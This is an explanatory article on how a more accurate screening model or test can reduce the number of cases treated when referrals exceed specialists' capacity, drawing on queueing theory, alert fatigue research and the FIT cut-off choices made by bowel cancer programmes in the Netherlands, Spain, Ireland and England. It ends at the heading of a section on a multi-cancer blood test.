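# When an accurate model harms a system by overloading the people it refers cases to

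## Why a better model can lead to fewer cases being treated

Screening programmes, hospitals and software companies use predictive models to sort through more cases than people could examine and refer some of them to human experts. Such a model may score blood tests, read X-rays, monitor hospital patients' vital signs or search program code for security flaws. A radiologist, surgeon or engineer must then check whether each flag is right and act on it. These specialists are few and take years to train, so the system's benefit depends on how many true cases they reach and how soon.

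The people who build and buy models mostly measure how well a model separates true cases from the rest, rather than how many cases get treated in time. Usually both improve together. Sometimes, though, a new model detects more disease than the old one but refers so many people to specialists that fewer of the sick get treatment in time. The new model may well still be the better one, and would have helped if someone had set a stricter threshold for referral.

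### Scores, thresholds and referrals

A *referral* is any case that a model, test or app sends to a human for follow-up, whether or not the flag is right. Most models produce a score, and somebody chooses a *threshold*, the score above which a case becomes a referral. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Specialists have more reason to care about *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are true cases, because it affects how much of their time goes to people who are ill. Their *capacity* is the number of referrals they can handle in a given time, and *utilisation* is the number of referrals that arrive in that time divided by capacity.

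A model's sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold at which it flags a case. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also flags more healthy people, and raising it reduces both numbers. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2026) points out that the threshold is the only choice left to the user after training. The model's ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. The area under the curve, the AUC, is the usual one-number summary, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. But a clinic uses one threshold at a time, and the AUC gives equal weight to thresholds that no clinic could practically use.

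A threshold chosen for one health system also doesn't transfer well to another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 on a scale of 100 and another needed 37, and specificity at those settings ranged from 83% to 96%.

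PPV depends on one more thing, the share of people who have the condition at all. If that share is *p*, then

PPV = *p* × sensitivity ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)].

When a disease is rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1, and the healthy people whom the model wrongly flags make up most of the denominator. A change of a few percentage points in specificity can then affect the specialists' workload more than any gain in sensitivity.

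### An invented example

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people in a year. Of these, 100 have the disease, and the specialists can see up to 500 referrals. The old model has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 96%, so it flags 70 of the sick and 396 of the 9,900 healthy. The specialists see all 466 referrals and find 70 cases.

The new model reaches 92% on both measures. It flags 92 of the sick, but also 792 of the healthy, so 884 people now need an appointment and only 500 are available. If the specialists see people in order of arrival, and the sick don't arrive any sooner than the healthy, they will see 57% of the sick people in the queue, or about 52. The programme therefore finds 18 fewer cases that year than it did with the old model.

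If we raise the new model's threshold until it refers only 500 people, and its sensitivity at that point is 80%, the specialists find 80 cases, ten more than they ever found with the old model.

| | Old model | New model, first threshold | New model, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 92% | 80% |
| Specificity | 96% | 92% | 95.8% |
| Referrals | 466 | 884 | 500 |
| PPV | 15.0% | 10.4% | 16.0% |
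| Balanced accuracy | 83% | 92% | 88% |
| Plain accuracy | 95.7% | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| Cases found that year | 70 | 52 | 80 |

Once every appointment is full, as in the bottom row, the number of cases found is the number of appointments times the PPV, so sensitivity matters only through its effect on PPV. Loosening the threshold raises referrals from 500 to 884, but only 12 of the 384 additional people are sick, or about one in 32. If people are seen in order of arrival, these 384 have the same chance of getting an appointment as the original 500, of whom about one in six is sick.

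With the looser threshold, the programme would need 673 appointments to match the old model's 70 cases, and 884 to get the full benefit of the new one. Sameni writes the limit as a cap on true and false positives together, and here false positives take up almost all of it. Even if a model caught all 100 sick people, the clinic would have room for only 400 false alarms, which requires a specificity of about 96%. At 92%, false alarms alone would exceed the clinic's capacity, whatever the model's sensitivity.

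The specialists will get to this year's missed cases next year, but that will leave fewer appointments for next year's cases. 384 people carry over, 40 of them sick. If another 10,000 people come for screening, the specialists use 384 appointments for the people carried over and 116 for new referrals, and again find about 52 cases. By the end of the second year, 768 people are waiting, and anyone who joins the queue faces a wait of a year and a half.

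This problem is hard to see from the usual measures alone. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rises from 83% to 92% with the change that loses cases, and is highest for the worst of the three arrangements. Plain accuracy, the share of all 10,000 people whom the model classifies correctly, does fall with that change, from 95.7% to 92.0%, but it is also unreliable, because it is slightly higher for the old model than for the arrangement that finds the most cases. A model that flagged nobody would have a plain accuracy of 99%, because 99% of the people are healthy and the measure counts everyone equally.

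*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulation based on patient data from eight New York hospitals. In the simulation, a physician assistant covers 200 patients in a shift and can check only some of them for sepsis. The study compared two models, with AUCs of 0.826 and 0.806, each at its own best threshold. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, timely treatment was 13.1% higher on average, and up to 22.8% higher, with the lower-AUC model. The two ROC curves cross, and the lower-AUC model was better over the range of thresholds that a busy assistant would use. For either model, fixed thresholds of the kind hospitals commonly choose lost up to 40% of the cases attainable with a threshold that took capacity into account.

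The patients, their risk scores and their outcomes came from hospital records, but the assistant's checks were simulated. The team's clinical collaborator supplied the key behavioural figures, which were a 10% chance of a check for an unflagged patient and a 60% chance for a flagged one. The result shows that the reversal can happen with real models and realistic numbers, but not how often it has happened on a ward.

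### Waiting lines

The invented example only compares the year's total referrals with its total appointments. In a real clinic, referrals arrive unevenly, and waits grow well before referrals outnumber appointments.

In the simplest model of a queue, people arrive at random and independently of one another, and a single specialist sees them one at a time, taking a random length of time over each. Write ρ for utilisation. The average number of people in the clinic, counting the one with the specialist, is ρ/(1 − ρ). The specialist is busy for a share ρ of the time, and taking that away leaves the average number waiting:

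ρ²/(1 − ρ)

This gives a queue of 8 people at 90% utilisation, 18 at 95% and 98 at 99%. Moving from 90% to 99% lets the specialist see a tenth more people but makes the queue twelve times as long. This happens because appointments left empty in a quiet week can't be used later, while the extra people from a busy week have to wait for a later gap, and gaps are rare at high utilisation. At 100% or above, the queue has no stable average.

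With the old model from the example, this formula gives a clinic running at 93% of capacity, about 13 people waiting and an average wait of ten days. The new model's stricter setting produces 500 referrals for 500 appointments, which is exactly 100% of capacity, and the queue would slowly lengthen over the years. So 80 cases is the upper limit, and a sensible programme would aim for slightly fewer. With 475 referrals, the average wait would be about two weeks.

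Real clinics differ from the formula in several ways, and not all in the same direction. Most have more than one specialist, and a large pool can handle high utilisation better than a small one. *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* uses a related formula, in which patients who find no free bed go elsewhere. With 200 beds, about 0.1% of patients find none free at 83% occupancy, 1% at 90% and 3% at 93%. This share rises much more slowly with occupancy than the one-server model would suggest, which is why no single "safe" utilisation holds for every service.

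Repeated queues and uneven demand make matters worse. *Appointment Scheduling Problem in Complexity Systems of the Healthcare Services* describes how outpatients queue twice, once for the appointment and again in the clinic on the day. A patient who then needs a scan and an operation must queue for those too. Demand also varies with the seasons and with public events, so it can average 90% of capacity over a year and still exceed 100% in some months.

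Patients also leave England's hospital waiting lists because they die, move away, pay for private care or become too ill for the operation. *A compartmental modelling methodology to support strategic decision making* reports that an early model of those lists failed its validation tests until its builder added these departures. They keep a queue shorter than the formula predicts, but some people leave because they have waited too long, so a shorter queue is not always a good sign. The length of a list is also a poor guide to waits. Between February 2020 and the end of 2023 the English list grew by 66%, from 4.57 million to 7.6 million, while the number of people waiting more than a year rose from 1,845 to 337,450.

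The formula also describes a long-run average, which a queue can take years to reach. In a clinic with 500 appointments a year, the average queue at 90% utilisation settles within about a year. At 99%, a queue that started empty would need well over a decade to approach its long-run average of 98 people. A twelve-month evaluation could therefore find tolerable waits in a clinic where they will later become bad.

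How long a patient waits depends on the length of the queue, its speed, and the order in which people are seen, according to *The NHS may have to prioritise the less sick* (2025), an analysis by the IFS, a British economics institute. If sick and healthy people take equally long to examine, moving the sickest forward does not shorten the average wait. It does change who waits, which can be most of what matters in a screening programme.

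### Three routes to harm

The simplest way a better model can lead to fewer cases being treated is by delaying treatment for the people it refers. In the example, 40 of the 92 sick people whom the new model flagged were still waiting for treatment at the end of the year. The harm from a delay depends on the disease. Chan and colleagues counted a sepsis case as a success only if treatment began within the eight-hour shift, because these patients do get treated eventually and the harm comes from being treated late. A delay of a few hours would not matter for a slow-growing tumour.

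A second route runs through people whom the model never scored. The specialists who follow up screening referrals usually see other patients too, for instance people who went to their doctor with symptoms. *Crowding out* is delay or loss of care for these others because new referrals use the same specialists. To see how costly it could be, suppose that the clinic in the example did find room for the extra 384 referrals by postponing 384 patients with symptoms, and that one in ten of those patients had the disease. It would find 12 more cases through screening and put off about 38. A study of the model's performance would record the 12 and miss the 38, because the postponed patients are not in its data. (Researchers have measured crowding out in England, in the case of a blood test for many cancers that has its own section below.)

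The third route is *alert fatigue*, in which people give less attention to flags. This can happen without a queue forming, because a doctor can dismiss an alert in a second. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is one of the more careful attempts to find out what alert fatigue consists of. It used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. These clinicians had received about 1.27 million on-screen reminders, for things such as vaccines, cancer screening and diabetes tests, and another 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

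The team tested whether clinicians were overloaded by alerts or growing numb to them. If they were overloaded, those who got more alerts per visit, or more uninformative ones, should accept fewer. If they were growing numb, acceptance of any new alert should start high and then fall. The records supported overload. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a given reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians with more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for the rest. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference. Of six new reminders with enough data, only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak and decline, probably because patients had already been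 vaccinated elsewhere.

The number of reminders a clinician accepts per visit is the number received multiplied by the chance of accepting each one, which falls as reminders increase. If the 30% figure is taken at face value, the number accepted peaks when a clinician receives about three reminders. The median clinician in the study was already receiving 3.2. Beyond the peak, each further reminder would lower the total accepted, much as the extra referrals in the screening example lowered the number of cases found.

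That extrapolation relies heavily on an observational study. The figure compares different clinicians, and those who got more reminders may have differed in other ways. Unexpectedly, clinicians who got more *drug* alerts were more likely to accept reminders. Fixed rules on age, sex and diagnosis triggered the reminders, not a learned model. The team also could not check which dismissals were mistakes, and many must have been right. Still, other research fits the general pattern. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies that looked at alerts from monitors. Thirty reported mainly bad effects, and in some of those, staff switched the alarms off. In the survey behind *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of doctors admitted to dismissing alerts unread.

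Overload can lead people to ignore a model's flags, but it may also lead them to rely on the model too much. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems (2025)* describes decision-makers who stop responding to recommendations once they are at capacity, because they can't act on them. It also cites evidence that people short of resources depend too heavily on an algorithm instead of thinking for themselves.

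To reduce the number of alerts, Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeat alerts from the sepsis model, but this can also cause harm. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, when this muting was modelled with the same software. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early, and the muting then blocks a second alert in the hours when it would have been useful. The finding comes from one regional health system that used a version without local tuning, so the drop may be smaller elsewhere.

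### When the harm arises

A better model can make results worse in this way only if someone chooses the threshold without regard to capacity, which is easy to do. A programme may fix a minimum sensitivity or weigh missed cases against false alarms, and neither method takes account of the number of appointments. Chan and colleagues prove that a threshold chosen this way is generally not the best one when capacity varies. The section on thresholds gives the rule for a better one.

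For the harm to last, capacity must also be slow to grow. If the clinic in the example could hire enough staff to go from 500 appointments to 884 within a few months, it would soon find 92 cases with the looser threshold, and the problem would end. If the bottleneck is doctors, who take a decade to train, the problem will last for years.

Even then, the harm occurs only if the queue ignores risk or is shared with other patients. If the specialists had seen the 884 referrals in order of score, highest first, their first 500 patients would have been the same people the stricter threshold selects, and they would have found the same 80 cases. Many services cannot sort referrals this way, because patients book online or by telephone, the referral letter may not include the score, and some services believe fairness requires treating everyone who asks equally. Sorting may also help less than the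 example suggests. When Chan and colleagues let the physician assistant favour high-scoring patients, fixed thresholds still lost up to half of the attainable cases at the lowest capacities. No ordering of the screening queue protects patients with symptoms if screening referrals are taking their appointments.

An inaccurate model causes two other harms that can resemble overload. It misses sick people and alarms healthy ones, however many specialists are available. The updated sepsis model shows why inaccuracy and overload should be kept separate. Wong and colleagues found it better than its predecessor on every measure, at every threshold and in all four health systems. With both models set to catch 60% of cases, PPV was 13% to 26%, up from 7% to 14%, so the better model created less work for the same number of cases caught. Most of its flags were still false, though, and they judged the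 burden of alerts high. Whether the improvement helps a given ward depends on whether the hospital uses it to reduce alerts or to catch more cases.

Overdiagnosis is a separate problem from overload. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* defines it as the detection of a real abnormality that would never have harmed the person if it had stayed undiscovered. The specialist correctly confirms the abnormality, and the patient has surgery or takes drugs without benefit. If a clinic had unlimited specialists, overload would disappear, and the new model in the example would find 92 cases to the old one's 70. Overdiagnosis would remain, and might get worse, since more people would reach treatment. In a clinic with limited specialists, the two problems make each other worse, because doctors cannot tell at the time of diagnosis which abnormalities are harmless, and patients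 who did not need treatment take up the same appointments as those who did.

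## Bowel cancer screening: thresholds set by the supply of colonoscopies

In many countries, bowel cancer screening starts with a stool sample that people take at home and post to a laboratory. The *faecal immunochemical test* (FIT) measures how much haemoglobin, the red protein in blood, the sample contains, in micrograms per gram of stool (µg/g). Cancers and large polyps tend to bleed, so a higher number means a higher risk. Each programme chooses its own cut-off and invites anyone who scores at or above it to a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any polyps. The cut-off does the same job as a model's threshold, although FIT is a chemical test rather than a model trained on data.

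Countries use very different cut-offs. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* gives 15 µg/g for the Czech programme, 20 for Denmark, 30 for France and 120 for England before its latest change. The supply of colonoscopies explains some of these differences.

FIT replaced an older stool test, the guaiac test, which misses more cancers. *Using resource modelling to inform decision making and service planning* (Sharp, Tilson and colleagues, 2013) modelled a programme with each test before Ireland began screening. In the first year, FIT would find 853 cancers and the guaiac test 309, but following up positive results would take 11,095 colonoscopies with FIT and 967 with the guaiac test. FIT would therefore find less than three times as many cancers but require eleven times as many colonoscopies. This gap is partly due to the cut-off and partly due to a second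 test that the guaiac scheme used to recheck weak positives. In a model of Ontario's programme, *Harms, benefits and costs of fecal immunochemical testing* found that FIT with a stricter cut-off, equivalent to about 40 µg/g, would need no more colonoscopies than the guaiac test and would still improve people's health more.

### The Netherlands in 2014

The Dutch programme, which offers FIT every two years to people aged 55 to 75, had to change its cut-off within months of starting, despite careful planning (Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues, 2017, *Real-time monitoring of results during first year of Dutch colorectal cancer screening*). The planners ran pilot studies, spent two years building an information system to track invitations, tests and colonoscopies, and phased the programme in by age so that colonoscopy capacity could grow over five years. They set the cut-off at 15 µg/g.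 From the pilots, they expected 60% of people to take part, 6.4% of participants to test positive, and a PPV of 51.6%. The PPV counted both cancers and *advanced adenomas*, which are polyps whose size or cells make them more likely to turn into cancer, as true cases.

In the first months of 2014, 71% of the people invited took part, 10.6% of participants tested positive, and the PPV was 42.1%. The plan implied 38 positive tests for every 1,000 people invited, but the programme was getting about 76.

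FIT was finding more disease than the planners had expected, with 5.8 cancers per 1,000 participants instead of 4.5, and 30.8 advanced adenomas instead of 23.8. But false positives exceeded expectations by a much larger proportion, with 50 per 1,000 participants, when the planners' figures imply about 27.

Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues suggest several causes. The first people invited were older than the population the programme would eventually cover, and older people test positive more often. The pilots had also used a different brand of FIT, because Dutch law required a public tender for the national contract. A later trial found that the two brands performed equally well, but that both gave more positives than in the previous round of testing, perhaps because the manufacturers had changed the fluid that preserves the sample. So the planners had kept the same cut-off, but its meaning had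 probably shifted. They now think it may be wise to pilot any newly chosen test first.

The programme's standard was a colonoscopy within three weeks of a positive test, and it stopped meeting that standard. The country as a whole had no spare colonoscopy capacity and no quick way to add any. If capacity had exactly matched the plan, twice as many people would have arrived as the clinics could see, and the wait for new patients would have grown by a month every month.

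The few extra weeks that people waited in the spring of 2014 may have done little or no harm. *Evaluation of the “Burgenland PREvention trial of colorectal cancer Disease with ImmunologiCal Testing”*, a study of an Austrian programme, cites a large American cohort in which the risk of cancer rose significantly only when people waited more than nine months after a positive FIT. But after nine months at the rate just described, new referrals would have faced a nine-month wait.

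The programme's managers could cut demand by raising the cut-off, postponing screening for some age groups, or no longer screening the oldest. They commissioned a simulation to compare these options, and it predicted that raising the cut-off would prevent more deaths than either alternative. In July 2014 the national public health institute, RIVM, raised the cut-off from 15 to 47 µg/g.

| Age-adjusted results | Planned, 15 µg/g | First half of 2014, 15 µg/g | Second half of 2014, 47 µg/g |
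|---|---|---|---|
| Participants testing positive | 6.4% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| PPV (cancer or advanced adenoma) | 51.6% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 participants | 4.5 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Advanced adenomas found per 1,000 | 23.8 | 30.8 | 20.6 |
| False positives per 1,000 | about 27 | 50 | 26 |

The change returned nearly every figure to its planned level. Demand for colonoscopies fell by 37% and false positives by 48%, while detection of cancer fell by 23% and detection of advanced adenomas by 33%.

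These before-and-after figures compare different people. But the laboratories had recorded everyone's exact score, so Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues could also work out whom the higher cut-off would have excluded in the first half of the year. It would have removed 6,433 of the 15,802 referrals, including 132 of the 911 people found to have cancer and 1,351 of the 4,319 with advanced adenomas. About one in 49 referrals with scores between 15 and 47 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 12 of those with scores of 47 or more.

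Even with the higher cut-off, the programme could not catch up by December, when it had invited 81% of the people due for screening in 2014. But some regions finished their lists early and invited another 38,288 people aged 60, so the shortage varied by region.

### What the higher cut-off cost

The new cut-off excluded some people who had disease that a colonoscopy would have found. Their outcomes depended on whether the next round of screening caught it in time.

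*The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program* (Kooyker, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues, 2020) compared two groups created by the 2014 change in cut-off. One group took their first test at a cut-off of 15 µg/g and the other at 47, and in 2016 both took their second at 47. In the first round, the lower cut-off found 11.8 more people with cancer or an advanced adenoma per 1,000 participants. After the second round, the cumulative totals were 52.6 per 1,000 in the group that started at 15 and 45.6 in the group that started at 47, a gap of 7.0. One further round had therefore recovered about two-fifths of the shortfall. For cancer alone, the totals were 7.5 and 6.9 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance after adjusting for age.

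The people most affected were the 10,961 who scored between 15 and 47 in 2014, were told their test was negative, and came back two years later. This time 23% tested positive, and doctors found cancer or an advanced adenoma in 1,319, about one in eight of the whole group. The rate was about one in 180 among people with no detectable blood in their first sample.

This recovery relied on people coming back. In the Netherlands, 93.5% of those invited again after taking part in 2014 took part again, and Kooyker and colleagues warn that a higher cut-off may do more harm in countries where fewer return. The recovery could not help the about 72,000 people aged 75 or 76 who took the test at the higher cut-off in 2014, because they were then too old to be invited again. Those who scored just under 47 would get no follow-up unless they developed symptoms.

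Other patients developed symptoms before their next test was due. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screening test and before the next one is an *interval cancer*. Toes-Zoutendijk, Kooyker and colleagues (2020), in *Incidence of Interval Colorectal Cancer After Negative Results*, compared the two Dutch cut-offs and found that FIT's sensitivity for cancer was lower at 47 µg/g, though still above 80%. Breekveldt, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues (2022), in *Factors associated with interval colorectal cancer after negative FIT*, then followed 2.15 million people with a negative first test at 47. Of these, 2,256 had an interval cancer, or 10.4 per 10,000. Doctors tended to find them late. In the colon, 28% of interval cancers had already spread to distant organs, compared with 7% of the cancers that screening found. (Some of that difference would exist at any cut-off, because fast-growing cancers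 are more likely to appear between tests.)

Breekveldt and colleagues also broke the interval cancers down by score, which gives a rough idea of how many were due to the higher cut-off. At least 497 of them, or 22%, were in people who had scored above 20 µg/g and would have been referred for colonoscopy under the original cut-off. Clinics would have had to examine about 56,000 more people to reach those 497. Half of the interval cancers, 1,143, were in people with no measurable blood in their sample, whom a lower cut-off would not have helped.

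The harm from raising the cut-off has been measured fairly well. Some cancers and many more adenomas were found two years late, and some cancers were found only when they caused symptoms. Nobody could measure the harm that leaving the cut-off at 15 would have done, because the long queue never formed, so the case for the Dutch decision still relies on the simulation that the managers used at the time.

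The programme has since become stable. RIVM's *Monitor Dutch colorectal cancer screening programme 2024* (2025) reports that 1.5 million people took part in 2024 and 4.5% of them were referred. For 96.1% of those referred, the clinic scheduled the first appointment within its standard of fifteen working days. The PPV had fallen to 31.4%, even though the definition now also counts a further kind of polyp. It fell largely because earlier rounds removed so much of the disease, so a cut-off that suits a programme's first years may not suit its tenth. Sensitivity for cancer was 73.1% among people invited in 2021. Among Dutch people aged 55 and over, the death rate from bowel cancer was 29.5% lower in 2023 than in 2013, the year before screening began, but these figures don't separate the effect of screening from that of better treatment.

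### Raising the cut-off or inviting fewer people

A programme short of colonoscopies can also keep its cut-off and screen fewer people. *Evidence-Based Selection on the Appropriate FIT Cut-Off Point in CRC Screening Programs* (Aznar-Gimeno, Carrera-Lasfuentes and colleagues, 2021) compared the two responses for the Spanish region of Aragón, when the pandemic had cut the number of colonoscopies hospitals could offer. The region screened people in their sixties at a cut-off of 20 µg/g. It had left out people in their fifties because its clinics were already busy with patients who had symptoms.

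The results are modelled from the scores and diagnoses recorded for 146,811 real invitations between 2014 and 2018. At a cut-off of 20 µg/g, every 100,000 invitations led to 6,606 referrals. The team tested what would happen if hospitals could do colonoscopies for only 60% to 90% of those referrals. In one scenario, the programme kept its cut-off and screened fewer people that year, either choosing them at random or giving priority to men, who have more disease. In the other, it screened everybody and raised the cut-off until referrals matched the colonoscopies available.

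| Colonoscopies available | Cut-off kept at 20, people chosen at random | Cut-off kept at 20, men first | Everyone screened, cut-off raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34 | 22 | 9 (at 25 µg/g) |
| 80% | 67 | 44 | 21 (at 32 µg/g) |
| 70% | 101 | 65 | 29 (at 40 µg/g) |
| 60% | 135 | 87 | 36 (at 51 µg/g) |

The table shows how many cancers doctors would miss or diagnose late each year per 100,000 people invited. Raising the cut-off roughly quartered that number. It helped less with high-risk adenomas, reducing the number missed or delayed from between 73 and 288 to between 29 and 145, and hardly at all with low-risk polyps. When people are left out at random, doing a tenth fewer colonoscopies means finding a tenth fewer lesions of every kind, whereas a higher cut-off leaves out the people who bleed least, who mostly have harmless polyps or nothing.

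The two numbers in each row measure slightly different things. In the random scenario the cancers are found late, because the people left out go back into the pool for the following year. If capacity stays at 90%, nobody with a lesion waits more than three years, but at lower capacities the delays keep growing. In the higher cut-off scenario, the programme tells the people left out that their test is negative, and they may hear nothing more until the next round. Aznar-Gimeno and colleagues did not model how disease progresses in the meantime, and they acknowledge that this may make the higher cut-off look better than it is, particularly if it stays in place for years. But the gap between 36 cancers and 135 is wide, and I would expect much of it to remain in a more realistic model.

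### Longer gaps between tests

*Modelling optimal use of temporarily restricted colonoscopy capacity* (de Jonge, van de Schootbrugge-Vandermeer and colleagues, 2022) considered testing people less often, which was not part of the Spanish analysis or among the three Dutch options of 2014. The study followed the pandemic's interruption of the Dutch programme, which restarted in June 2020 with 35% of its usual colonoscopies. It used MISCAN-Colon, which simulates people from birth to death as they develop polyps and cancers, to test measures lasting eighteen months.

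Three of the measures avoided similar numbers of colonoscopies but differed in how many years of life were lost. Raising the cut-off from 47 to 60 µg/g avoided 18,700 colonoscopies, with 3,200 years of life lost across the population by 2050. Skipping the tests due at ages 63 and 65 avoided 16,100, with 5,200 years lost. Lengthening the gap between tests from 24 to 34 months avoided 18,000, with 1,100 years lost.

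The longer gap led to slightly fewer deaths from bowel cancer than an immediate return to normal. A person due for tests at 71, 73 and 75 would have them some months later, so the last test would fall at an age when cancer is more common. Years of life were still lost, because people saved at that age have fewer years left. The result depends on the programme still offering the last test to people who have passed 75. When de Jonge and colleagues assumed that it would not, up to 18,100 years of life were lost with the longer gap, and it was no longer the best choice. A gap of 36 months also did much worse than one of 34, with 5,300 years of life lost.

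*Colorectal Cancer Screening within Colonoscopy Capacity Constraints* (McFerran, O’Mahony and colleagues, 2022) applies the same simulation to permanent screening arrangements in Ireland. A 2009 assessment had recommended testing people there aged 55 to 74 every two years, with a cut-off of 20 µg/g. Ireland could not provide enough colonoscopies for this, so the programme opened in 2012 only for people in their sixties, and in early 2014 it raised the cut-off to 45 µg/g.

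The team simulated 525 combinations of age range, interval and cut-off. The nearest match to Irish policy, a test every two years from 60 to 70 at 40 µg/g, required 464 colonoscopies per 1,000 people over their lifetimes. A test every four years from 60 to 72 at 10 µg/g required 437, prevented 15% more deaths from bowel cancer and cost 23% less. A test every five years from 55 to 75, also at 10 µg/g, required 455 and prevented 29% more deaths, but cost more.

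At 10 µg/g, about 4.2% of healthy people test positive, compared with 1.3% at 40, so each round produces far more false alarms. The longer gap between tests makes up for this by reducing the number of rounds. McFerran and colleagues attribute the gain to diminishing returns, since a test soon after the last one finds less new disease. Dutch monitoring figures for 2024 show a similar pattern, with screening finding cancer or an advanced polyp in 1.78% of people taking their first test and 1.10% of those who had been tested before.

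McFerran and colleagues note that no trial or observational study has examined the long-term effect of different screening intervals. The answer depends on how often a cancer that doesn't bleed at one test will bleed at the next, which they had to assume. They also assumed that everybody takes every test, while in Ireland about 40% do, and they used Dutch rates of disease. A British model by Whyte and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, favouring a test every two years, a narrow age range and a high cut-off. The two teams made different assumptions about how well FIT detects cancers and adenomas, but using the British figures did not remove the disagreement, and McFerran and colleagues could not fully explain it.

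Earlier studies with MISCAN-Colon had also favoured high cut-offs but had not modelled intervals of four or five years. This is a good reason to doubt that raising the cut-off is always the best response to a shortage, though not yet enough to justify a country moving to four-yearly tests without a trial.

### England lowers its cut-off

England has had one of the highest cut-offs in Europe and is now lowering it as it recruits staff. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) describes a phased move from 120 to 80 µg/g, which all screening centres should complete by March 2028. Scotland has always used 80, Wales has already moved to it, and Northern Ireland was still at 120 when England's change began. The committee recommended a more sensitive test in 2018, and it recommends a cut-off of 20 in the long term.

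A model built at the University of Sheffield predicts 36% more positive tests each year, with 663 more cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps found. After 25 years, it predicts 867 fewer deaths from bowel cancer a year. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* puts the increase in screening colonoscopies at 35% and the increase in cancers found early at about 11%. So the extra colonoscopies would find cancer about a third as often as the present ones do, but still more often than Dutch colonoscopies did in people scoring between 15 and 47.

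The first eight services to try the lower cut-off found more than 60 additional cancers and nearly 500 high-risk polyps. NHS England says closer work between screening and diagnostic teams got more people checked sooner. The announcement gives no figures for how many more colonoscopies this took, or for how long patients with symptoms waited at the same hospitals. Without those figures, readers can't judge whether the rest of the country can lower the cut-off without delaying care for those patients. The charity Cancer Research UK says in Gunn (2026), *NHS increasing bowel cancer screening sensitivity in England*, that the NHS must have the capacity to do the follow-up tests quickly.

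### Whether a high cut-off excuses a shortage

Some people object to any cut-off set by the supply of colonoscopies. Those who run such a programme know that some of the people they reassure have cancer. Governments also face less pressure to pay for more colonoscopists once waiting times look acceptable. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues took up a version of this objection themselves, citing the old principle that a country should secure the resources for follow-up and treatment before it begins screening.

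They replied that the principle did not apply to the Dutch change, because capacity was not the only reason for it. At 15 µg/g the test was producing more false alarms than the Dutch Health Council had judged acceptable, and the higher cut-off restored the intended balance of benefit and harm. The figures give this some support, since false positives and detected cancers both returned almost exactly to the planned rates. But the same paper describes longer waits, a national shortage and an immediate decision, and Kooyker and colleagues later named colonoscopy demand as a main reason for the change. It seems unlikely that the institute would have tripled the cut-off mid-year if the clinics had had spare capacity.

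A stronger reply is that when the number of colonoscopies is fixed, a lower cut-off only changes who gets them, and the Spanish figures suggest that the change is for the worse. A government might respond to a long queue by hiring more colonoscopists, but if it did not, the people waiting would be harmed.

That reply holds for a single year but is less convincing over ten. Ireland raised its cut-off in 2014 because it was short of colonoscopies. McFerran and colleagues point out that when it later planned to expand capacity, it promised to restore the wider age range but did not mention the cut-off. In England, ten years will have passed between the committee's recommendation and the end of the rollout. McFerran and colleagues worry that governments have come to accept far too little screening because two-yearly tests are the norm. In their model, with no limit on colonoscopies, yearly tests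 from age 50 to 80 with a cut-off of 10 µg/g gave the best value for money. This would prevent about twice as many deaths as Irish policy but need nearly eight times as many colonoscopies.

The number of deaths a high cut-off fails to prevent depends on where a programme starts. *Benefits of colorectal cancer screening using fecal immunochemical testing* models 1,000 women from the age of 40. Without screening, 33.2 die of bowel cancer. Screening at a cut-off of 50 µg/g reduces this to 11.7 with 1,410 colonoscopies, and a cut-off of 20 reduces it to 10.0 with 2,021. Moving from no screening to a cut-off of 50 takes about 62 colonoscopies for each death prevented, and moving from 50 to 20 takes about 360. Using a cut-off of 50 for younger women, 30 for those in their sixties and 20 for the over-seventies achieves nearly two-thirds of the gain from moving everyone from 50 to 20, with 222 more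 colonoscopies than using 50 at all ages.

Colonoscopy also carries some risk, which would be a reason to keep the cut-off above zero even if colonoscopists were plentiful. RIVM recorded 194 complications in 59,576 procedures in 2024, and two of those patients died. Whether preventing one death is worth 360 colonoscopies depends on money and other patients' needs, and a programme can answer that question only if it publishes an estimate of the deaths a lower cut-off would prevent. England published its estimate of 867 deaths a year before lowering its cut-off. A government that sets a high cut-off without publishing such an estimate makes it hard for anyone to argue for more colonoscopists.

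## A blood test for many cancers and longer waits for other patients in England

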